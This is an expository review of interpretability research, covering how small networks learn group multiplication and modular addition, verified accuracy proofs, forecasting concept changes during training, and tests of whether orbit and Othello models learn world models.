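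The evidence looked strong. Traces from the two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's scores for the 120 possible answers, and removing the remaining variance didn't affect the loss. The researchers also recovered the standard matrices for ρ(ab) from the activations almost perfectly. Deleting the part of the activations that encoded these matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

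But Chughtai and colleagues had not shown how the neurons multiply the matrices, except in the simple case of the sign. Each neuron adds up its inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. In the neurons associated with the standard representation, only 11 percent of the variance matched ρ(ab). About 77 percent matched ρ(a) or ρ(b) separately, and 12 percent matched none of the three. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the unmatched 12 percent was a by-product of multiplying with ReLUs.

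They also trained networks on six other groups and concluded that all the networks used the same general method, though not always the same representations. Networks with identical designs and training data could learn different representations from different random starting points. The researchers were puzzled that networks trained on S₅ learned the standard representation more often than "standard-sign", another 4 × 4 representation that should have performed better for the same total size of weights.

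### Permutations as cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on S₅ and on permutations of six objects, and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a larger one, such as the 24 permutations of five cards that leave the fifth card in place. Combining each of these with the same permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that move the fifth card to first place. Five such cosets divide up all 120 permutations.

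The first clue came from a histogram of one neuron's values before the ReLU, which showed that the neuron took almost the same value on every permutation in a coset of a particular 20-element subgroup. The researchers then compared every neuron with all 156 subgroups of S₅, or all 1,455 subgroups of S₆. They scored the fit by adding up the variance within the cosets and dividing by the neuron's total variance, so a neuron that is constant on each coset scores zero. Over 99.2 percent of neurons scored below 1, and most of those scored below one millionth. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on S₅.

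Suppose such a neuron checks whether two shuffles together move the card in position 1 to position 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some position j, and the second moves the card in some position k to position 5. Together they move the card from position 1 to position 5 exactly when j = k. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the neuron adds a number that depends on j (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for j = 1 to 5) to one that depends on k (−4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for k = 1 to 5). The two numbers cancel when j = k. If j = 2 and k = 4, the total is 4, and the neuron is active.

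A ReLU also outputs zero for negative totals, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. If both neurons output zero, the card has moved from position 1 to position 5. Checking all 25 pairs of starting and ending positions is enough to identify any permutation of five cards.

Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. They argued that coset neurons would produce the patterns that Chughtai and colleagues had seen. In the card example, the trace counts the cards that the network's answer and the correct answer send to the same place, which is also the number of cosets the two answers share. A network that only counted shared cosets would therefore give scores that closely match the traces.

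The researchers then changed the networks to test their explanation. Swapping the parts that process the first and second permutations reduced accuracy to 1 percent. Reversing the sign of one part's output reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both left it at 100 percent, as one would expect if the neurons depend on two numbers cancelling. Replacing each ReLU with the absolute value, which turns negative totals positive, reduced the loss by a factor of about five million. The researchers thought that cosets, but not representations, explain this strange result.

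### An account that combines them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on networks trained to add mod 53. The size of a subgroup always divides the size of the group, and 53 is prime, so this group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group. The coset explanation therefore can't be true of these networks, but the interventions had nearly the same effects as before.

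| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition mod 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two input parts | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one part | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both parts | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss here too, because it roughly doubled the network's final scores. A ReLU's output equals half its input plus half the input's absolute value, and the half-input terms cancel when the network adds its neurons together. Doubling the scores lowers the loss if the network is already choosing the right answers. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but the fact that it passed them was weak evidence for it.

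Wu and colleagues looked for structure that both earlier teams had missed. If four cards sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, every permutation of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron. The 3 × 3 matrix for that rotation or reflection acts on all of space, but it only rearranges the four corners. Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors that the matrices rearrange in this way a ρ-set. For five cards, the smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

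They found that each neuron used two vectors, b and b′, from a ρ-set, along with a direction, a, that many neurons shared. Given inputs x and y, a group of these neurons adds the following to the score of an answer z:

−Σ [b · ρ(z)b′] × ReLU[b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′], summed over all pairs b and b′.

This formula combines the two earlier accounts. The matrices ρ come from representation theory. All permutations y that send b′ to the same place give the neuron the same input, so the neuron's values are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues also proved that any function with both earlier properties must have this form. The formula also shows how the neurons work together. The score depends only on how z differs from the right answer, so the network handles every pair of inputs in the same way.

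The new account also explains the puzzling result about the standard representation. A complete set of neurons needs one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in the ρ-set. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for standard-sign has 10 and needs 100. This is good evidence for ρ-sets, because the earlier team had already published that result.

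### Scoring an explanation with a proof

To compare the explanations more rigorously, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs that a network has at least a certain accuracy. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation. It finds the margin by which the right answer outscores the best wrong answer in the idealised network, then uses the differences between the two networks' weights to calculate how much of that margin the real network could lose.

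Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points. If the real network's lead could be at most 6 points smaller, the network must still choose the right answer. If it could be 12 points smaller, the verifier can't count that input as correct, although the network may well get it right. The share of inputs that pass is therefore a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A false explanation can lower this minimum but can't raise it above the true accuracy.

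Trying every input would give the network's exact accuracy without explaining how it works, so a proof based on a good explanation should be faster than that, as well as guaranteeing a high minimum accuracy. For S₅, trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations took 2.20 seconds on average, while the proof from ρ-sets took 0.75 seconds.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. The coset explanation gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0 percent for every network. The ρ-set explanation gave a bound of at least 95 percent for 45 of them, but 0 percent for about half. When the researchers inspected the networks in that half, they found that many did not fit the ρ-set explanation. In some, the direction *a* varied between neurons, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Every network, including those the researchers couldn't explain, had the properties that both earlier teams had described.

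So the earlier descriptions were accurate but incomplete. The coset account didn't specify which values the neurons should take when they don't cancel, or how strongly each neuron should affect each answer. It also left out the bias, a fixed number that the network adds to each answer's score. The verifier had to use the worst case for everything the explanation didn't specify. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic, so a guarantee of zero isn't strong evidence that an explanation is wrong. If the guarantee is high, the explanation very likely accounts for the network's accuracy, though a different explanation might do so equally well.

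The method also offers some protection against Doppelgängers. If an unnoticed set of neurons did the same work as the known ones, the real network's weights would differ from the idealised ones. Because the proof takes account of the whole network, a large difference would lower the guarantee, even if the extra neurons never changed an answer. Nobody has a similar proof for a language model's concept of a place, and it would be hard to construct one without a precise definition of a right answer.

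### Clocks, pizzas and approximate cosets

Researchers also found several apparently different solutions to modular addition. As *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts, Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that some networks use the rotation method, which they called the clock, while others use an unfamiliar method they called the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7. Any two hours whose midpoint lies in the direction of 7, or of 1 on the opposite side, add up to 2. The method fails for 9 and 3 because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. The network needs other frequencies to handle such pairs.

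Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) described a simpler network that uses every available frequency. For addition mod 113 that would be 56 frequencies, compared with the five that Nanda and colleagues found.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these networks follow one general method. They first hypothesized that networks would learn the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, you can identify a number mod 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. Remainders of 3 and 10, for example, identify the number 10. Early results supported the hypothesis, because networks preferred frequencies that divide the modulus exactly. But many networks learned only one such frequency, together with others that didn't divide the modulus, and the researchers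 found no meaningful difference between neurons with the two kinds of frequency.

McCracken and colleagues therefore loosened the idea of a coset. For addition mod 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds identically to all multiples of 6, which together form a coset. Addition mod 67 has no such cosets, but a neuron with frequency 11 still responds almost identically to nearby multiples of 6. If its response to 0 is 1, its response to 6 is 0.996 and its response to 12 is 0.98. They call such a set an approximate coset. On their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and the network finds the answer where these overlap.

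They also estimated how many frequencies a network needs. If it uses m random frequencies for addition mod n, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least q, as long as

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2q)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For n = 113, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. In the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n, as the theory predicted. They don't know why networks with one hidden layer use every frequency when the inputs are plain labels, but far fewer when the networks can learn how to encode the inputs. They raise the possibility that the networks are learning something that they and earlier researchers have missed.

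Whether the clock and the pizza are the same solution depends on the level of description. Both divide the numbers into similar sets, but they combine the two inputs differently. They can be treated as the same when studying which numbers a network groups together, but not when predicting the effect of changing an activation. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use cosets or approximate cosets for every group. Their argument relies on the claim that Stander and colleagues refuted the representation account, but Wu and colleagues had found that both accounts describe real properties of the networks.

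### Two readings of the disagreement

Someone who accepts the streetlight objection could say that familiar mathematics misled the researchers. Chughtai and colleagues say their project began with a conversation at a party, in which a friend saw the connection between permutations and representation theory. Stander and colleagues compared each neuron with a complete list of known subgroups. McCracken and colleagues expected a famous theorem to apply. Each team soon found evidence for its idea, and the first two claimed to have completely characterised or reverse-engineered the networks.

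The patterns they reported were real, but they inferred too much about how the networks produced them. Further research exposed these mistakes through close study of single neurons, frequencies that didn't fit a theorem, and proofs that guaranteed nothing. Less than two years separated the first paper on permutations from the account by Wu and colleagues. This supports faul_sname's view that researchers can make progress by trying something simple and following up the surprises. But the conditions were ideal, because the networks were tiny, the researchers could test every input, and mathematicians had long studied the tasks. Even so, about half of the networks trained on S₅ still have no useful guarantee.

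The proofs also address part of the streetlight objection. Researchers can learn from a low guarantee that an explanation may be incomplete, even if they wouldn't recognise the missing concept. Finding that concept is a separate problem, and here every candidate came from existing mathematics. Rotations, representations, cosets and the Chinese remainder theorem are standard. A ρ-set combines standard definitions under a new name, and an approximate coset is a looser version of an old idea. The pizza method was unfamiliar, but it only requires averaging points on a circle. If a network had used an idea from outside existing mathematics, the verifier might still have returned a guarantee of zero, but these experiments give little indication of whether anyone could then have worked out the idea.

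## Predicting a change in a network's concepts before it shows in behaviour

The teams that explained group multiplication studied networks that had finished training, so they never had to predict what a network would learn next. Benson-Tilsen's forecasting experiment would require this, since its interpreter has to notice Bayesian reasoning before the mind uses it openly. He didn't say how to train the mind, what would count as open use or how to score the interpreter. Several published studies contain parts of such an experiment.

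### A protocol for the forecast

The training tasks should reward Bayesian reasoning without naming it. One could be a betting game with two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 80 percent of the time. If the network is equally likely to have either coin, two heads in a row raise the probability that it has the biased one to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.25) = 0.72. Other tasks could involve locating a ball from blurred pictures or finding the faulty part in a machine.

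A network could do fairly well on each task with a separate trick. Bayesian reasoning uses the same calculation in all of them, because each independent clue shifts the logarithm of the odds by a fixed amount. In the coin game, every head adds ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 in favour of the biased coin, and every tail subtracts 0.92. An interpreter could look for a running total of this kind that the network begins to use across several tasks.

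The researchers also have to decide in advance what counts as open use. They could test the network on a new kind of task, in which it is given a starting probability and the reliability of each clue and has to work out the updated probability. The transition would be the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) with an average error on this task below 5 percentage points.

One team would train perhaps 40 networks. For half of them, it would give each task its own arbitrary rule for combining clues, so that Bayesian reasoning never helps. A second team, which doesn't know which networks these are, would receive activations from a random half of the layers at some early checkpoints, and a third team would receive the other half. If both teams forecast well, their success probably doesn't depend on finding one particular place in the network. In the harder version, nobody tells the interpreters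 that the idea is Bayesian reasoning. They see the new task only in an arbitrary code, and have to forecast when the network will start to solve it.

Before anyone opens the later checkpoints, the interpreters register a probability p that the transition will happen within a set period, such as the next 2,000 training steps. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the average of (p − o)², where o is 1 if the transition happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the transition happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If half of the networks make the transition in that period, always forecasting 70 percent gives an average of 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent.

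Another group should make forecasts from the networks' behaviour alone, including their mistakes. The value of looking inside is then

skill = 1 − (interpreters' score) / (behaviour-only score).

If the interpreters score 0.10 and the behaviour-only group scores 0.20, the skill is 0.5. If the skill is zero or below, looking inside the network didn't help.

### Grokking and progress measures

Grokking is a network's sudden success on new inputs long after it has memorised its training data. It is a natural place to try such forecasts because accuracy gives little warning of it. Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures to find out whether their addition network had been making hidden progress. Both use the five frequencies of the finished network's rotation method.

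For each possible answer, the network's scores form a table with one entry for each of the 12,769 pairs of inputs. A Fourier transform rewrites the table as a sum of 12,769 waves. To compute the restricted loss, the researchers keep only the constant term and the 20 waves needed for rotation at the five frequencies, then measure the network's error with the altered scores. If the restricted loss is low, the rotation method can already solve the task by itself.

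For the excluded loss, the researchers instead remove the five frequencies, keep everything else, and measure the error on the training sums only. They expected memorised answers to be spread over many waves, so that removing a few would do little harm. A rise in the excluded loss therefore suggests that the network has begun to use rotation even for sums it had memorised.

During the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell with the ordinary training loss, as expected if the network was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary loss stayed flat on both the training sums and the held-out sums. Performance on the held-out sums suddenly improved between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the network lost its memorised solution. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because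 rotation solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other regularisation.

So the general solution was forming for about 8,000 passes before it showed in the network's accuracy. But nobody could have used these two measures to forecast the jump, because the five frequencies came from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the transition will happen. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, researchers typically derive progress measures this way, by analysing the finished mechanism and then going back to earlier checkpoints.

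The team also tracked two quantities that can be computed without the five frequencies. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly while the rotation mechanism was forming, but that fall doesn't show what is forming. The concentration of the network's weights on a few frequencies is more informative, but it rose sharply only when the improvement was already under way.

Someone who knows the result could do better with a new network by following all 56 frequencies from the start, seeing which were growing, and registering a predicted date for the jump. That would be a real forecast, but only under the easy version of the protocol, because she would already know what the network was going to learn.

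*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes 2023 work by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a general one that is more efficient under weight decay. They predicted two new effects and then confirmed them. In ungrokking, a network loses a general solution it had already learned. In semi-grokking, the late improvement stops at partial accuracy. But these predictions came from a theory of training, so they don't show that anyone can forecast a change by reading a network's internals.

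### Steering a concept before prompts elicit it

Interventions can sometimes reveal an ability that ordinary prompts don't. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise, to draw coloured circles on request. Its training pictures showed large red, large blue and small red circles. The researchers then asked for small blue circles, which it had never seen, and used trained classifiers to judge the colour and size of what it drew.

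At first the model drew something close to one of the training classes. When the researchers plotted its accuracy on colour against its accuracy on size, they saw the path turn suddenly at a certain point in training. They suspected that the model could now change colour and size independently, even though ordinary requests still failed. To check this, they went back to saved checkpoints and tried two other ways of asking:

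- In the latent intervention, they added or subtracted the component of the model's activations that corresponded to a concept such as blue.
- In overprompting, they exaggerated the colour in the request. The model received colours as three numbers for red, green and blue, and they changed (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), for example, to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 training steps, which was also when the path turned. Ordinary requests worked from about 8,000 steps in some runs and not at all in others. The researchers also took the part of a finished network that processes requests and put it into earlier checkpoints. If the finished network responded to ordinary requests, this worked from about the same time as the first two methods. They concluded that the model first learns to manipulate the concepts and then to connect requests to that ability.

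The gap can be much longer with real photographs. The researchers trained another model on celebrity portraits that included no women with hats. Latent interventions began to make it produce such images after about 500,000 steps, but ordinary requests still didn't after 2 million.

The interventions changed what the model drew, which is better evidence of an early internal change than a probe would give. The researchers also predicted what the turn meant by making a guess before they tested it. But they didn't forecast when ordinary requests would start to work, and a confident forecast would have been wrong in the runs where those requests never worked. They had also chosen the concepts themselves, so there was nothing unfamiliar to find.

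An observer might also have noticed the change without access to the model's activations, by studying its mistakes. The turn appeared in the pictures, and overprompting is just a stronger request. The behaviour-only group in the protocol should therefore see the model's mistakes as well as its accuracy.

Park and colleagues contrast their result with grokking, where the internal mechanism builds up gradually. In their model, the internal change was sudden. If this is common, an interpreter may get no warning before the concepts change, and can only hope to notice the change before it affects behaviour.

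### Following features through pretraining

A language model learns thousands of concepts that no researcher chose. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder to follow such concepts through training. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses a single list of features for many checkpoints. If each checkpoint had its own sparse autoencoder, feature 12 in one would be unrelated to feature 12 in the next.

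For each piece of text x, the crosscoder combines the activations from all the checkpoints into one set of feature strengths fᵢ(x). It then reconstructs the activations a at each checkpoint t separately:

a(x, t) ≈ b(t) + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ(t), summed over the features i.

Here b(t) is a constant vector. The direction dᵢ(t) can change from one checkpoint to the next, and its length shows how strongly the model represents the feature at each checkpoint. If a feature doesn't exist yet, training pushes the length towards zero. To check this interpretation, Ge and colleagues trained probes to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The probes' error was lower where the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

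One study tracked features across 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, language models whose developers published copies from throughout training. Some features were present in the randomly initialised network and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, the model seemed to learn mainly how often words and pairs of words occur. Features that respond to the previous word mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which recognise that a word has occurred before and help to predict what followed it last time, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 across 100 features, and the complexity ratings came from another language model.

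The change around step 1,000 resembles an ontological shift. Most features' directions after the change were nearly at right angles to their directions before it, so a probe trained before the change would probably fail afterwards. A crosscoder can follow a feature through such a rotation, so it is a promising method for the test of surviving a shift. But features that had barely begun to form before step 1,000 may not have had a meaningful direction to rotate.

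Grammar tasks link features to behaviour more directly. To complete "The teachers near the desk" with "are" rather than "is", a model has to ignore the nearer noun. Ge and colleagues found that features for plural nouns formed before those that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". A few tens of features were enough to disrupt or restore performance on this task and two others.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study when each feature starts to matter. They compared sets of three checkpoints from models with about a billion parameters. For each feature, they estimated how much deleting it would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form. They divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total over all three. A feature for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students", mattered most at the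 middle checkpoint. It scored 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 after Pythia had trained on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A feature for prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99.

Pythia's accuracy on these grammar tests rose from about 50 percent to over 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed roughly level. Its features kept changing, and detectors for grammatical categories replaced many detectors for particular words. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features for single languages later merged into features that worked in several. This merging is a better example of reorganisation than the arrival of one new feature, and accuracy on the tests barely changed during it.

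Neither team predicted a change in advance. Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints because they already knew that performance or activations had shifted there. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find when semantic features appeared in existing checkpoints. The crosscoder combines activations from every checkpoint to compute a feature's strength, so activations from the finished model help to identify a feature at step 1,000 that might have been unrecognisable at the time.

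The concepts were less predetermined than in the experiments with circles. Both crosscoder teams found their features without labels, and only afterwards looked for familiar types or named them. But they chose which features to study closely largely by their effect on known grammatical tasks, and Bayazit and colleagues left features unnamed if they couldn't interpret them. To make a real forecast, researchers could train a crosscoder only on checkpoints up to step 5,000, identify the features that are growing, and record which abilities they expect to improve and when. They could then use the later checkpoints to check the timing, but not their interpretation of the features.

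### A reorganisation within a single prompt

Researchers can study such a change without training a network. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, got Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B to rearrange its representations of familiar words while it read one long prompt. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a square grid. The prompt listed the words visited on a walk across the grid, without mentioning the grid itself. To continue the list correctly, the model had to name a neighbour of the last word.

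The researchers measured how well the model's activations matched the grid by their Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over neighbouring words i and j,

where h is a word's average activation vector over the last 50 words of the prompt. Suppose three words are in a row on the grid. If their activations lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. If they lie at 0, 2 and 1, it is 4 + 1 = 5. Lower energy means that neighbours on the grid are closer together in the model, though it would also be zero if every word had the same activations. Park and colleagues ruled this out by checking that the words stayed distinct.

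As the prompt grew longer, the energy fell and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. The researchers also plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most, and the plot looked like the grid once the prompt contained enough of the walk. Unlike calculating the energy, making the plot doesn't require knowing which words are neighbours. This matters for the test of an unfamiliar concept, because an interpreter who had never seen the grid could have discovered it from the plot, although Park and colleagues had designed the grid themselves and were looking for it.

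When they put the days of the week in a new circular order, the usual weekly circle remained in the two strongest directions and the new order appeared in the next two. The model still learned to follow the new order. This looks more like a separate subsystem than a reorganisation of the old concepts. Benson-Tilsen describes most people's knowledge of quantum mechanics in the same way. A researcher who looked only at the two strongest directions would have missed the new order.

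A model that has formed a new arrangement may not be able to use it for anything else. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in four other models. These models usually predicted a valid next word when they continued the walk directly. They did much worse when the walk was in a user's message and they had to answer after a few formatting tokens, even though their activations during the walk matched the grid about equally well in both cases.

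In a second task, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as matching each word to the one two steps below it on the grid. The models reached about 40 percent accuracy on a 4 × 4 grid. When the researchers gave the coordinates explicitly, some models exceeded 75 percent, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues describe the new representations as largely inert. If an interpreter had seen the grid form and predicted that the model would soon reason about it, the prediction would often have been wrong.

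Both teams knew the grid and analysed the change after it had happened, but their task would make an easy pilot for the forecasting protocol. Researchers could generate hundreds of walks on different grids, with random word lists as controls. Interpreters would see activations from half the layers for the first part of each prompt, and forecast when accuracy would pass a threshold. Park and colleagues found that accuracy starts to rise rapidly at a prompt length that follows a power law in the size of the grid. Researchers could fit that law on small grids and register a prediction for a larger one. The behaviour-only group should have this law too, because otherwise the interpreters might get credit for a pattern that is visible in behaviour alone.

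### Recording the birth of each concept

Changes in a network's concepts are easier to forecast for someone who has followed the network since the start of training. One proposal for eliciting latent knowledge is to interpret a network while it trains and record when each term in its ontology appears. The idea comes from the philosophy of language. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because people gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers learned the name from earlier ones. A term's current role might not settle what it refers to, so its history could help.

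Under this proposal, experts in interpretability would train an AI system, called a reporter, to imitate their work. For each part of the network, the reporter would receive the current weights and activations, earlier versions with its interpretations of them, and the past and upcoming training data. If the next batch of data teaches the network to recognise cats, the reporter could watch for a cat detector. The hope is that people can understand the network completely while it is simple, and continue to understand it as it grows more complex. The proposal assumes that, even if the network goes through changes like scientific revolutions, no single change will be so abrupt that earlier interpretations stop helping the reporter interpret the network.

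The studies of pretraining give some reasons to doubt the proposal. Bayazit and colleagues found that features from early checkpoints are generally harder for people to interpret, so a young network may not be the easy starting point the proposal needs. In the Pythia models, a large share of the features began to form at around the same time, so the reporter would have to record thousands of new features at once. A curriculum that introduced one subject at a time would spread them out, but might also produce a different network. And when BLOOM's separate features for several languages merge into one, the record needs a rule for whether the new feature keeps their meaning.

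Keeping the record is becoming more practical. The computation a crosscoder requires grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, which limits how closely it can follow training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies the same method to the weights that convert a language model's final activations into scores for each possible next token. This version needs only the saved weights, so researchers don't have to choose labels or a collection of texts. But it would miss concepts that form in earlier layers, and it also fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once.

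A reporter that works during training can't use later checkpoints, so its predictions are easy to test against them. It would have to name a feature at step 5,000 and predict which inputs the feature will respond to at step 50,000. If the name still fits after the network has changed, the interpretation has held; otherwise, researchers can find the checkpoint where it stopped fitting and see what else changed there.

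## Networks trained on worlds whose laws the experimenter knows

Nobody has a complete description of what produced a collection of photographs or web pages, so nobody can say exactly what a network trained on them ought to have learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the training data themselves. For example, the program that moves the planets in a simulated solar system contains a law of gravity, and the researchers can record every mass, position and force. They then have a complete description of the simulated world, though the network may model it differently.

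### Predicting orbits and learning forces

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let him predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's concepts also apply to problems that ellipses don't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict orbits had learned Newton's kind of knowledge or only Kepler's.

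They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that the network could treat positions like words. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

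The researchers developed the inductive bias probe to find out what else the network had learned. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when its examples allow several. If a network has learned a particular model of the world, that model should influence how it generalises from a few examples of a new task. The probe examines this generalisation and, despite its name, doesn't read activations.

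The method is easiest to explain for the board game Othello, which the researchers also studied. Two games can reach the same board through different orders of moves. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples, and recorded the labels it gave to other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels. A network that generalises by board should meet two conditions:

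- It gives the same label to games that reach the same board, which the researchers call respecting state.
- It doesn't consistently give the same label to games that reach different boards, which they call distinguishing state.

The second condition is necessary because a network that gave every game the same label would meet the first one perfectly.

For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the new tasks were simple functions of these. The researchers compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. When the oracle makes similar predictions for two moments, the network should too. But the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

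Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force. They first gave it the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of 1,000 predictions and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, F was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), so the force didn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

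The researchers conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The oracle's success shows that the task was possible and that the search works when the predictions follow a simple law. The five formulas are weaker evidence that the network used five laws, because a single complicated rule could have produced the same results. All five samples came from the same set of test systems, and a search for a formula can be unstable when no simple one fits.

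Failing this kind of test also doesn't show that a system has no concept of force. The researchers gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models made mostly poor predictions for the other positions, although their training text contains plenty about Newton's law. The test measures whether a concept guides generalisation on a particular task, so it can miss a concept that the system has but doesn't apply there.

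### Othello boards with the same legal moves

The Othello results came closer to identifying an ontology mismatch. The networks nearly always predicted legal moves, but when researchers fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, the networks often got some tiles wrong. The incorrect board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one, which suggested that the networks were grouping together boards with the same legal moves.

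To check, the researchers separated pairs of different boards that had the same legal moves from pairs that had different legal moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 when the legal moves were the same. Four other kinds of network showed the same pattern. The networks only tend to classify boards by legal moves, since a network that used nothing else should score close to zero on pairs with the same legal moves.

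The experimenters knew the real board, so they could see which distinctions the network didn't make. They still had to come up with legal moves as an alternative themselves. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test a proposed world model but can't produce one.

The probe can also understate what a network has learned. Pretraining barely changed the transformer's score for respecting the board (0.70, compared with 0.71 for an untrained network) and lowered its score for distinguishing boards from 0.84 to 0.62. Yet in another test, the pretrained transformer learned to predict which colour had more tiles with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for one trained from scratch. Pretraining had therefore taught it something useful about the tiles that the two scores didn't capture.

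### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed to learn Newton's law because of how its designers set it up. The first problem it identifies is that each of the 7,000 bins starts training with a random vector, so the network initially has no information about which bins are neighbours. In the network Vafa's group released, a linear probe recovered a bin's coordinate from its vector with an R² of only about 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit. Points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this roughly can't accurately calculate the distances that Newton's law depends on.

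Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on ordinary numerical coordinates. They added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the networks to cope with their own small errors. With the right amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than networks that used bins. But they didn't represent force precisely until the researchers also limited how many past positions the networks could use.

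This matters because Newton's law determines acceleration. Over a short time step, the last two positions and the acceleration give the next position:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

Suppose a planet's coordinate was 0 and is now 1. Without any force, it would next be 2. If it is 1.9 instead, acceleration accounts for the difference of −0.1. A network that receives only two positions therefore has to compute the acceleration in some form, whereas one that receives 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

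The researchers trained linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity:

| Positions the network can use | Fit (R²) for force | Fit (R²) for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

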